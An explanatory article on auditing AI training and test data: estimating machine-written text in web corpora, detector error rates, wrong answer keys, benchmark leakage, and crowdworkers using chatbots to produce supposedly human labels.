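# Rechecking trusted AI training and test data when detection methods improve

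## What trusted reference data is and how it fails

Trusted reference data is data that AI developers treat as correct, or as written by people, without checking it again. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on such data and test them on more of it. Much of it dates from years when nobody could reliably detect machine-written text, wrong answer keys, or test questions that had also appeared in training data. Detection has since improved, so rechecking the data can reveal problems that earlier checks missed.

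### The four kinds

Nearly all trusted reference data, by volume, is pretraining text, from which a model first learns to predict the next word. Its largest source is the public web (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*). Developers trust this text to be mostly human writing, often only because of its date. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), which describes a detector of machine-written text, takes its human examples from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked to by Reddit users, and treats them as certainly human because the collection dates from 2019. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) uses the same reasoning for 34,925 abstracts from the journal PNAS, dated 2009 to 2018.

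The assumption looks safe for PNAS but is weaker for the open web. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) excluded some pre-2022 web snippets from their set of reliably human documents because the snippets came with machine-written summaries or looked like machine-translated spam. Visokay and colleagues assume only that such text was rare in the early years, which is easier to defend.

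Preference data records which of two answers a person liked better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a minimal record consisting of a prompt, two candidate responses, and a label that is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second. Despite the name "human preference data", both responses normally come from language models by design. Developers trust only that a person made the choice and, often, that a person wrote the prompt.

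A gold label, or key, is the answer recorded as correct for an item, such as "abusive" for a comment or "shows a tumour" for a scan. Developers use gold labels to train and score models, and they trust the labels to be right.

Benchmark answers are gold labels, but each one matters more than a typical training label. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-ended benchmark as one where every problem has one definite final answer, and a response counts as correct if it reaches that answer in any equivalent form. One wrong label among a million training examples may have little effect, but one wrong answer in the key to a 200-question test can change a model's score by half a percentage point.

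The model being tested must also not have seen the benchmark's answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares this to teachers writing exam questions that are new to their students, because otherwise the exam measures memory. A score is useful only if it is evidence of something beyond the test itself. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) discusses this property, called construct validity.

### One preference pair, from annotator to score

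Defects in this data spread, and the example of a single preference pair shows how. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA built a public set of 40,476 such pairs. For one of the coding questions, the prompt came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered. Two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Between three and five people with work experience in software engineering then compared the responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use language models.

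NVIDIA then combined these opinions into one score for each pair. It dropped any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining pair, it kept the three scores that agreed most closely and rounded their average, but discarded the pair if those three scores were more than two points apart. It excluded pairs with a final score of zero, which meant a tie, from the next step.

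That step was to train a reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality. Training on preference pairs pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Wang and colleagues built theirs from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. Once trained, a reward model replaces the annotators and can score any number of responses without a person reading them. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses: providing the target in reinforcement learning, filtering training data, and picking the best of several responses at the moment of use. Reward models are themselves tested on benchmarks. In most of REWARDBENCH 2, the reward model scores one good response and three bad ones to the same prompt, and its result counts as correct if the good one gets the highest score.

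Wang and colleagues used their reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The reward model scored Llama's responses, and training made responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Llama's score on MT Bench, a test of 80 two-turn conversations graded by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 8.29 to 9.24.

Suppose, purely as a thought experiment, that three of five annotators had ignored the ban and pasted both responses into the same chatbot. Their scores would probably agree closely, so the filter would keep them and discard the two from annotators who had read the responses themselves. Agreement between annotators, which developers treat as a sign of quality, would rise. The reward model would learn the chatbot's preferences as if they were human ones, and the model trained on its scores would shift towards them too. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 is known to favour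 its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. If the chatbot and the benchmark's grader came from the same model family, the defect could even raise the trained model's benchmark score.

The same study contains a real case of annotators' habits affecting a trained model, though the habits were not defective. NVIDIA instructed the coding annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on the coding pairs scored just 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, which measures only correctness and where guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions are the reason.

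### Mislabelled, machine-made, leaked

An item is mislabelled if its gold label is wrong, whoever or whatever produced it. It is machine-made if a language model produced the part that others trust as human, such as the text of a web page or the choice in a preference pair. It has leaked if the item or its answer appears in the training data of the model under test. (Many authors call leakage "contamination", but the same word also serves for machine-written text in a corpus.)

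An item can have any one of these defects without the others. A key is wrong if it doesn't give the true answer to the question. A label is machine-made if a machine produced it, but the label itself may not show this, since a chatbot's "B" looks exactly like a person's. Leakage depends on both the item and the model. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tests seven models on the problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics contest from February 2026. All seven models are older than the contest, so the problems cannot have leaked into them, though they may well leak into later models.

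A preference pair is meant to record a human's choice, so a chatbot's choice makes it untrustworthy even when the annotator would have chosen the same way. For a gold label, correctness matters more than origin. For the factuality part of REWARDBENCH 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge separately whether each response was accurate, and assigned a label only where both agreed. Such a label may be correct, but its origin can still skew a test. For some prompts in the first RewardBench, GPT-4's judgments determined which responses counted as correct, and Wang and colleagues argue that this favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. They also grant that GPT-4's labels were better than those of careless human annotators, so replacing machine labels with human ones would not automatically fix the data.

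Some labels also mix human and model judgment. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images and text, describes a process in which existing reward models rank the responses and human annotators start from that ranking. A person makes the final choice, but it is hard to tell afterwards how much the ranking influenced it.

Experts, for their part, supply wrong labels. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat every label as a measurement with an error in it:

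$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the true label. The other terms are errors due to the item's difficulty ($\beta_j$), the annotator's lasting tendencies ($\rho_i$), and the occasion ($\sigma_{ijt}$), such as fatigue. In one of their examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. Expertise fixes that kind of error, but it helps much less when an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true on the first pass and false on the second. It also does not supply an assumption missing from a physics problem.

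Grading errors and honest disagreement can both be mistaken for mislabels. Ansari and colleagues show a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, where the key is $\frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$ and a model answered $\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}}$. The expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. Disagreement arises over questions such as whether a remark is hateful, where Chew and colleagues allow that the true label may differ between annotators. A key can hardly be wrong when no single answer is right. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, separate such items from wrong keys. They consider the disputed items tolerable in preference training, where noise averages out over many examples, but poorly suited to a benchmark.

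The remaining hard case is a correct answer key that a model has memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test that gives the model part of a mathematics problem, such as the first 60%, and checks whether its continuation matches the missing text and contains the right answer. A model that answers correctly after seeing only part of a question probably did not work the answer out. Leakage also varies in degree. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large corpora, distinguishes between questions that appear with their answers exactly as in the benchmark, questions whose answers appear in different words, and questions that appear without an answer.

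These defects need different repairs. If the answer key is wrong, a developer can correct it and grade the model's stored outputs again (rescoring). If a machine produced a preference label, somebody has to ask a person which output they prefer. Correcting the key doesn't fix leakage, so the developer needs new items and has to run the model again. The same item can also have more than one defect. For example, a model that has memorised a wrong key gets credit for repeating the error.

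### Detectors and their errors

A detector is any procedure that examines an item and either flags it as defective or lets it pass. It may be a classifier trained on human-written and machine-written text, a chatbot with a suitable prompt, a search through a corpus, or a physicist working by hand. Three numbers describe how well it works. Its false-positive rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Its sensitivity is the share of defective items that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are defective.

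Precision is what a team going through a pile of flagged items will notice, and it depends on how common the defect is. If a share $p$ of the items is defective, and the detector has sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Take 100,000 documents of which 1,000 are machine-written:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
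|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 97% | 0.5% | 970 | 495 | 66% |
| 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 10 | 99% |

Although the detector in the top row sounds respectable, more than half of its flags are wrong. For the same reason, the share of items that a detector flags differs from the share that is defective, and Visokay and colleagues correct for the difference. The bottom row uses figures that Desai and colleagues report for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on English text. It caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and flagged one of 9,687 human ones. On 812 news articles newer than the model, however, it flagged 0.5%, the same rate as in the middle row. Some of those flags may be correct, because only another detector had classified the articles as human, and nobody can verify who wrote them.

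Measuring a false-positive rate requires items known to be sound, so Anand used problems newer than the models. Given the first 80% of an AIME 2026 problem, the models completed the rest word for word in 6.2% of cases. AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is often all that is left to guess after the first 80%. When the models were given 60% or less, there were no exact matches. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires items known to be defective. Anand found almost no distinctive recall in models derived from others that earlier work had flagged heavily, and so advises treating a clean result as weak evidence.

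Precision also falls as a team works down a ranked list. Land and Bikel rank benchmark items by how the answers of 114 models depart from the answer key. Of the top 200 items, 95% had a wrong key. Of all the items the method flagged, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer. Both percentages were measured against a consensus that GPT-5.4 drew from the judgements of several strong models.

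### Why a verdict can change when the data has not

Sports authorities have faced this problem for years. In January, the International Testing Agency (ITA, 2026), an anti-doping body, reported on stored samples from the 2016 Rio Olympics that laboratories had declared negative at the time. A new analysis brought the number of positive findings to ten, mostly because chemists could now detect steroid traces that older methods had missed. The samples were the same, and the steroids were already on the 2016 list of banned substances. A positive result did not settle a case, because each athlete could request analysis of a second sample.

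Text detection has improved at least as fast. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents to models from different years and asked who had written the prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and answering "human" every time would have scored 50%, so its "human" verdict was almost no evidence that a person had written a document. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. More sensitive detectors expose documents that once passed, and detectors with a lower false-positive rate also clear documents that older ones had flagged.

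Anyone who can solve a problem can detect an error in its answer key. While the best models failed most hard questions, a model's disagreement with a key was weak evidence that the key was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol was strong enough for Ansari and colleagues to use its disagreements as a filter. For four of their six benchmarks, they sent physicists only the questions on which every attempt by the model had been graded wrong.

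A verdict can also change because the definition of machine-written text has changed. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues use count a human text as machine-written after any pass through a language model. In one benchmark's most lightly edited versions, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text AI-assisted only if the editing passes a threshold. A lightly edited essay can therefore fail under the first definition and pass under the second without either detector making a mistake.

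## Machine-written text in pretraining corpora

Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read, so an auditor who wants to know how much of one is machine-written has to rely on detectors. Running a detector is easier than interpreting its flags.

### How detectors judge a text

Pangram, like many detectors, is a classifier trained on labelled examples. Its maker also publishes a smaller open version, built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, which scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). Such classifiers do best on text that resembles their training examples. When Visokay and colleagues excluded test texts that came from the same collection as the open version's training data, the share of fully machine-written English texts it detected fell from 90% to 73%.

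Binoculars, another detector, needs no labelled examples. It uses two ordinary language models, and relies on the fact that language models tend to write words that other models would also have predicted. Its score for a text $x$ is

$$B(x) = \frac{\log \mathrm{PPL}_{M_1}(x)}{\log \mathrm{XPPL}_{M_1,M_2}(x)}$$

PPL is the perplexity of the text, which is high if the model $M_1$ gave low probabilities to the words that actually came next. XPPL, the cross-perplexity, instead measures how unlikely one model's predicted next words are under the other model's probabilities. Dividing by XPPL adjusts for subjects where any next word is hard to guess. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

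Another way to detect machine-written text is to ask a chatbot. Desai and colleagues gave frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) one document and one prompt, with no web access and no other texts for comparison. The models first had to list observations, each with a quotation and a note on whether it pointed to a person or a machine. They then estimated what share of the prose was machine-written and, separately, what share of the ideas came from a machine. A share of 0.5 or more counted as machine-written. Listing observations first made GPT-6.1 Sol more than ten points better at recognising human ideas in machine prose. Typical clues were hedged assertions for machine prose and precise technical detail for human ideas.

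This hardly worked in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B, released that July, classified the prose correctly in 30.5% of the 860 documents in the comparison over time, slightly less than it would have scored by answering "human" every time. Accuracy has since risen steeply, apparently as a by-product of general progress. Across 61 models, it had a 0.94 correlation with an index of overall capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models were also trained on more machine-written text, because the web is full of it.

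The main test, published on 1 December 2026, used 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. Pangram 4.1 did as well as Gemini 4 Carbon on the fully machine-written texts. It flagged none of the 9,687 human-written texts, while Carbon flagged one and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, flagged 2.15%. The models may have seen some of these benchmarks in training, but on 200 stories from after their training cutoffs, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

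The human texts were unusually clean, though. Desai and colleagues began with 11,689 and excluded 2,002 from the false-positive test, including everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation. Before this cleaning, Carbon judged 99.7% of the supposedly human texts correctly, so it flagged about 35 instead of one. Nearly all of those 35 were therefore among the documents the team removed. Carbon may have been right about them, or it may be worse at languages other than English, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which. A real web corpus contains many such documents, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% is a best case.

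Machine-edited text is harder to detect. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote, rewrote or polished the prose, Carbon detected the model's involvement in 81% of cases and the specialised detector ProseLens did so in 46%.

### What counts as machine-written

Some of those misses come down to definition, since the benchmarks count even a very light edit as machine prose. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, found five definitions in the research literature and added two of their own. They start from what they call a text's genesis, a record of whether a person or a model produced each token (a word or piece of a word). The commonest definition gives the whole document one label:

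$$\text{machine-written if } \frac{\text{tokens from a model}}{\text{all tokens}} \geq \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and many studies never state it. Other definitions label each sentence, or mark where the text switches between human and machine writing, given a fixed number of switches. Two more depend on a policy. One counts a sentence only if its content breaks the policy, and the other only if the prompt behind it did. The last two depend on whether the words match a reference collection, either of human writing in general or of one author's work, regardless of who produced them.

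Suppose someone writes a 400-word article and has a chatbot add a closing summary, which makes up 30% of the tokens. The article counts as human-written with $\tau = 0.5$ and as machine-written with $\tau = 0.2$. A sentence-level definition flags only the summary. A prompt-based definition flags nothing if the policy allows summaries.

For pretraining, the token share is the most useful of these measures, because a model learns from every token and whether the writer was allowed to use a chatbot doesn't affect the result. Surveys of the web count pages instead, so a page with one machine-written section can count the same as a page written entirely by machine.

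Choosing a detector can also mean choosing, without noticing, a definition of machine-written text. Dycke and colleagues recorded 99 people writing with and without language models, and Visokay and colleagues later ran two detectors on the resulting texts. The open version of Pangram flagged 94% of the co-written texts and Binoculars flagged 34%, although both detected about 72% of fully machine-written English texts in another benchmark. An auditor who switched from Pangram to Binoculars could therefore report a large fall in machine-written text even if the corpus had not changed.

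### From flags to a share of the corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, mostly old, and 0.5% of them are machine-written. A detector with 97% sensitivity catches 485 of the 500 machine-written documents. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 995 of the 99,500 human documents, so its precision is 33%. Deleting everything it flagged would remove about two human documents for each machine-written one. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there are about 10 false flags and the precision is 98%.

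Estimating how much of the corpus is machine-written is easier than finding the individual documents, because the auditor doesn't need to know which flags are right. Let $q$ be the share of documents that the detector flags, with $s$, $f$ and $p$ as in the formula for precision. The flags consist of correct ones and false ones, so $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example with the 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags 1,480 documents, or 1.48%. The formula gives (1.48 − 1) / (97 − 1), which is 0.5%, the true share.

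The accuracy of the estimate depends on the two error rates. An auditor who wrongly believes that the false-positive rate is 0.5% will get an estimate of 1%, double the true share, and one who believes it is 1.5% will get a negative estimate. For an old corpus with little machine-written text, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, while sensitivity matters more for a recent one. Visokay and colleagues calculate that they would have understated the machine-written share by roughly a fifth if they had relied on the overly favorable test results from the open detector's own training collection.

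Benchmarks are a poor guide to the false-positive rate on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the open detector's threshold to flag 1% of human-written benchmark text, then ran it on web pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, so the cause may be page templates rather than the writing. Measuring the false-positive rate on old web pages avoids relying on benchmarks, as long as people wrote those pages.

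### How much of the web is machine-written

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports signs of machine writing or substantial machine editing on one in ten web pages from July 2026. Pew drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2021 to July 2026. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose web archive supplies many pretraining corpora. Pew scored all 490,000 pages with the open version of Pangram and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a sign of machine writing.

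The series begins almost two years before ChatGPT, so its early pages can be used to check for false positives. The open detector flagged about 1% of them. Pangram's commercial version flagged far fewer, so Pew treats most of the open detector's early flags as mistakes. The two versions agreed on 96% of the 62,370 pages that both scored, but when most pages are human-written, two detectors agree most of the time just by passing them. Pew reports a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.61. This implies that random flagging at the same rates would have produced about 90% agreement. The detectors agree well enough for following a trend, but Pew warns against treating the result for a single page as final.

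Pew's figure of one in ten is the share flagged, with no correction for detection errors. Correcting it with a 1% false-positive rate and 72% sensitivity gives about 13%. The sensitivity figure is rough because Visokay and colleagues measured it at a different threshold.

Visokay and colleagues' estimate is much higher. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and corrected for both kinds of error separately for each type of page. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained machine-written or machine-edited text. For English-only pages, the fairest comparison with Pew, the estimate was 33%.

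Both studies used the same archive and the same main detector, yet their results differ widely. Missed pages alone can't plausibly explain the gap, since Pew's detector would have to catch only 28% of machine-written pages. Some of the gap probably comes from page selection, because Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, 58% of the archive, while Pew's published method mentions no minimum length. The two teams' settings also differ, since the same detector flagged about 1% of old pages for Pew and 4.5% of old English-only pages for Visokay and colleagues.

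The higher estimate comes from the better method, but it still contains errors. Its model puts the machine-written share for 2019 at between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well linked a website is. Hardly anyone was publishing machine-written pages then, so part of this share must be detector error that the correction missed. The method also assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. This holds for human-written pages, where both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million old English pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. But the detectors tend to miss the same machine-written documents, which lowers the estimate.

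Machine-written text makes up a larger share of newly published text than of the web as a whole, because old pages stay online. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal and colleagues (2026) classified roughly 35% of websites published by mid-2025 as machine-written or machine-assisted, according to the abstract in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). Pew also found 35% among pages in the July 2026 snapshot with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. The match is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers more than three years of publishing and only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date. Graphite, a search-optimisation firm, classified a higher share, 49.9% of new English-language articles in early 2026, as mainly machine-written, according to Search Engine Journal.

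Models are trained on a filtered selection of this text. In *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (September 2026), Russell, Glickenhaus and colleagues measured the machine-written share of web text after quality filtering, which Desai and colleagues report was 31.1% of tokens for August 2026. Ordinary quality filters therefore leave much machine-written text in place, which is unsurprising because many of them select for fluent, tidy prose.

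The machine-written share varies with the source of a page. Visokay and colleagues estimate it at 29.5% on .com domains but only about 6% on .edu and .gov. They estimate 27.5% on the least-linked websites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6% on the most-linked. Pew Research Center also finds a higher share on .com than on .gov, but its figures are lower. In the first half of 2026 it flagged 9.35% of .com pages and 0.76% of .gov pages, though the .gov figure rests on about five flagged pages. A developer could cut the machine-written share considerably by favouring certain sources, without relying on a detector to classify individual pages. The resulting corpus would contain far less text from small businesses and local clubs, and more from government bodies.

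All these figures are less reliable outside English. Visokay and colleagues estimate the share on pages without any English at 17%, but the open detector caught only 36% of the machine-written text in their multilingual benchmark, and they had no test data for the languages of more than half of the non-English pages.

### Is text from before November 2022 safe?

A simpler approach is to skip detectors and trust everything older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. For English text, the evidence mostly supports this rule. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial version, on 20,100 random pages from snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021. It flagged two pages, and found no machine writing in any of the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. Even if Pangram 4 caught only a tenth of what older models wrote, two flags would mean about 20 machine-written pages, or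 0.1% of the sample.

But the rule only concerns text from modern language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 produced some web text before ChatGPT, an amount Visokay and colleagues treat as negligible. Machine translation and automatic spam are older than either model. A page from an early translation program didn't come from a modern language model, but it isn't a person's own prose either. Detectors that look for patterns typical of chatbots may well classify such pages as human, so Pangram 4's two flags are little evidence of how common they are. The risk is greatest outside English, where a page may exist only because somebody ran an English one through a translator. Because of this risk, Desai and colleagues left all their non-English documents out of the false-positive test.

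The rule also depends on which date an auditor uses. A snapshot from 2021 can't contain text from 2023, but a page dated 2021 can, because its owner may have revised it or made up the date. Old documents can pick up new text, like the machine-written summaries attached to the old snippets that Desai and colleagues had to remove from their human set. Dates also sometimes misled their models. When the prose was a model's version of human ideas and Claude Opus 5.5 argued that the text was too old to be machine-written, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with its usual 80%. Such errors were fairly rare. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more than four verdicts on prose for Opus 5.5 and two other strong models.

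The relevant date is when a crawler saved the page. For English text saved before November 2022, that date is probably better evidence of whether a person wrote it than a detector with a 1% false-positive rate, because most of the text the detector flagged would be human-written.

### Whether such text harms training

The main worry is model collapse, a loss of quality in models that learn from the output of earlier models. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) explains it through scaling laws, the formulas that describe how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Model output tends to leave out rare things. Suppose that the facts to be learned follow a typical pattern in which the $i$-th most common one turns up with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. Suppose also that a model's output contains only the $k$ most common facts. Another model that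 trains on nothing but this output never meets the rest, and its error can't fall below their combined probability:

$$\sum_{i>k} p_i \;\propto\; k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

With $\beta = 1.5$ and $k = 10{,}000$, for example, the error stops falling at about 0.8%, however much more of the same text the developer adds. If each generation of models learns from the one before, more of the rare facts can disappear each time. If the mix includes human text, which still contains those facts, the error stalls only until there is enough human text to cover what the machine-written part lacks, then starts falling again. The paper backs up the theory with experiments on an arithmetic task and on text generation with Llama 2.

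Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested mixtures on a much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models on web text, machine-written text, and combinations of the two. The machine-written text included web pages that a model had rephrased and textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, but a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same error five to ten times faster when the data budget was large. Training on textbook-style text alone led to noticeably higher error on many kinds of text, and mixtures that contained it showed some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

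These results conflict less than they seem to, because a rephrased page can keep the rare names, facts and opinions of its human-written original, while text generated from scratch can contain only what the model already produces by itself. On this reading, the harm comes from losing human content, and machine wording itself may do little damage or even help.

The web contains both kinds of machine-written text. A plumber who has a chatbot tidy up a description of his services publishes something like Kang and colleagues' rephrased pages. A site that turns a list of search terms into 10,000 articles publishes something closer to their textbooks, but no developer has chosen the topics or discarded the failures. The surveys mostly put both kinds into one category. The web's machine-written text was made to be found by search engines, while the experiment's was made for training. The 31.1% share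 in filtered web text therefore may not have the same effect as the one-third share that worked so well in the experiment, although the two figures are close.

Kang and colleagues also tested only one round of training on machine-written text, whereas the web accumulates text from successive generations of models. The abstract by Dolezal and colleagues says that machine-written text is making the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone. If this is right, there is some evidence outside the laboratory for the loss of rare content, though the abstract describes the web, not the models trained on it. The evidence so far suggests that mixed web text is unlikely to cause a sudden collapse. A slow loss of uncommon knowledge is harder to rule out, because it would barely change the average error on a large test set.

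### When filtering is enough and when a model is in doubt

For a corpus that nobody has used yet, filtering is usually enough, and it works much better on recent text than on old text. If 30% of 100,000 pages from 2026 were machine-written, the detector from the earlier example, with 97% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, would flag 29,100 pages correctly and 700 wrongly. Its precision would be 98%, compared with 33% on the old corpus. It therefore makes sense to filter only the newer snapshots.

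Even then, the false flags may fall mostly on certain kinds of writing. Deleting everything the open version of Pangram flagged, at the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, would have removed more than a quarter of the old pages that mix English with another language. Developers could find this problem by testing the filter on old pages of each kind before deleting anything. They can also label flagged pages and keep some of them, which would let them control the mixture and revise their choices when detectors improve.

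How much any filter helps depends on the size of the training run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on raw Common Crawl text with models trained on filtered selections. The models trained on raw text eventually perform better, but this is projected to take as many as $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, far more than present training runs use. The raw text dates from before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text, so the result doesn't show that a developer with enough computing power can safely ignore machine-written text.

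Nobody can simply remove pages from a model that has already been trained on them. Retraining is expensive, and the share of machine-written text in the corpus is rarely a good enough reason for it. A model that answers questions correctly and writes well doesn't get worse when a new detector finds machine-written pages in its training data. For a general-purpose model whose English web text comes from snapshots before November 2022, the share is probably so small that it would be hard to justify retraining because of it.

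The case for rechecking is stronger when the text's use depends on people having written it. A detector trained on machine-written examples labeled as human has learned to pass some machine-written text, and its maker should replace those examples and retrain it. The same goes for a study that uses a corpus as a record of how people write. Developers also often judge a pretrained model by how well it predicts web text held back from training. If 31% of the held-back tokens are machine-written, a good result partly measures how well the model predicts other models' output. The model may be fine, and the developer only needs to repeat the measurement on text known to be human-written.

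Machine-written text that makes up 0.5% of a corpus is trivial if it is spread evenly, but not if it accounts for most of the text in one small language or on one rare disease. A developer who finds such a cluster should test the model on that language or subject first. If the model does badly, further training on sound text may fix the problem without retraining from scratch.

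## Machine help behind human labels and preferences

Text detectors can't check preference labels, because the labels contain no text. An annotator's preference for response A is recorded as one number, which looks the same whether the annotator read both responses, copied a chatbot's verdict or clicked at random. Detecting machine text in the responses doesn't help either, since language models normally wrote both. To learn whether a person made the choice, an auditor has to compare many labels or find records of how the annotator worked.

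### How often crowdworkers use language models

Most measurements come from writing tasks, where there is text to examine. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (June 2023) tested workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers were paid a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, and 44 of them produced 46 different summaries. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught only six of ten summaries that the team had made with ChatGPT, so the team trained its own classifier on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human summaries, mostly from a 2019 study that had used the same task.

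The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written when the team set the threshold at a probability above 50%, and 15 (33%) when it required 98%. The study's estimate of 33% to 46% is the range between these two thresholds. Sampling error widens the uncertainty, with confidence intervals running from 20% to 61%.

The team also logged every keystroke and paste, which gave it an independent check on the classifier. Five workers' summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written at the stricter setting. Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted in parts of the abstract and rearranged them. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so the pasted text must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot. The classifier flagged ten of those 13.

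A month later the researchers moved the task to Prolific, a platform for academic studies. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that around 30% of the summaries there were machine-assisted. The researchers then divided 720 workers among nine versions of the task, which combined different instructions with different obstacles. With no countermeasures, the estimate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions forbade ChatGPT and the abstract appeared as an image, so its text couldn't be copied. Blocking copy and paste worked about as well, but it also removed the paste records that help an auditor.

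Asking the workers afterwards whether they had used a chatbot was of limited help. The team had strong evidence that 31 of them had, such as an impossibly fast completion or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of those 31 admitted it.

These figures are now more than three years old, and newer ones vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, and checked paste events, keystrokes and timing for signs of chatbot use. They found signs in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and they counted a sentence polished by a chatbot the same as an answer written entirely by one. Even so, the gap is large enough that the rate in one pool of workers is a poor guide to the rate in another.

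Researchers who collect such data often notice the problem. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen workers use language models. The true number is probably higher, since only five of the 44 had used an automatic detector, and the most experienced researchers reported such cases more often. Of the 44, 25 said they had excluded the affected responses, 12 had kept them with a label, and six had kept them without any special treatment (respondents could give more than one answer). Some datasets therefore probably contain machine-written answers that their makers knew about but didn't mark.

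### Why these rates do not carry over to preferences

Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, which makes it unusually tempting to outsource. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot when choosing between two short answers. Pasting the prompt and both responses into a chatbot can take longer than making the choice, and a worker who only wants to finish quickly can click at random. The temptation grows when the responses are long pieces of code and the annotator must justify the choice in writing, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. The rate of chatbot use for preference labels could be well below 33% or well above 46%, and it surely differs between projects.

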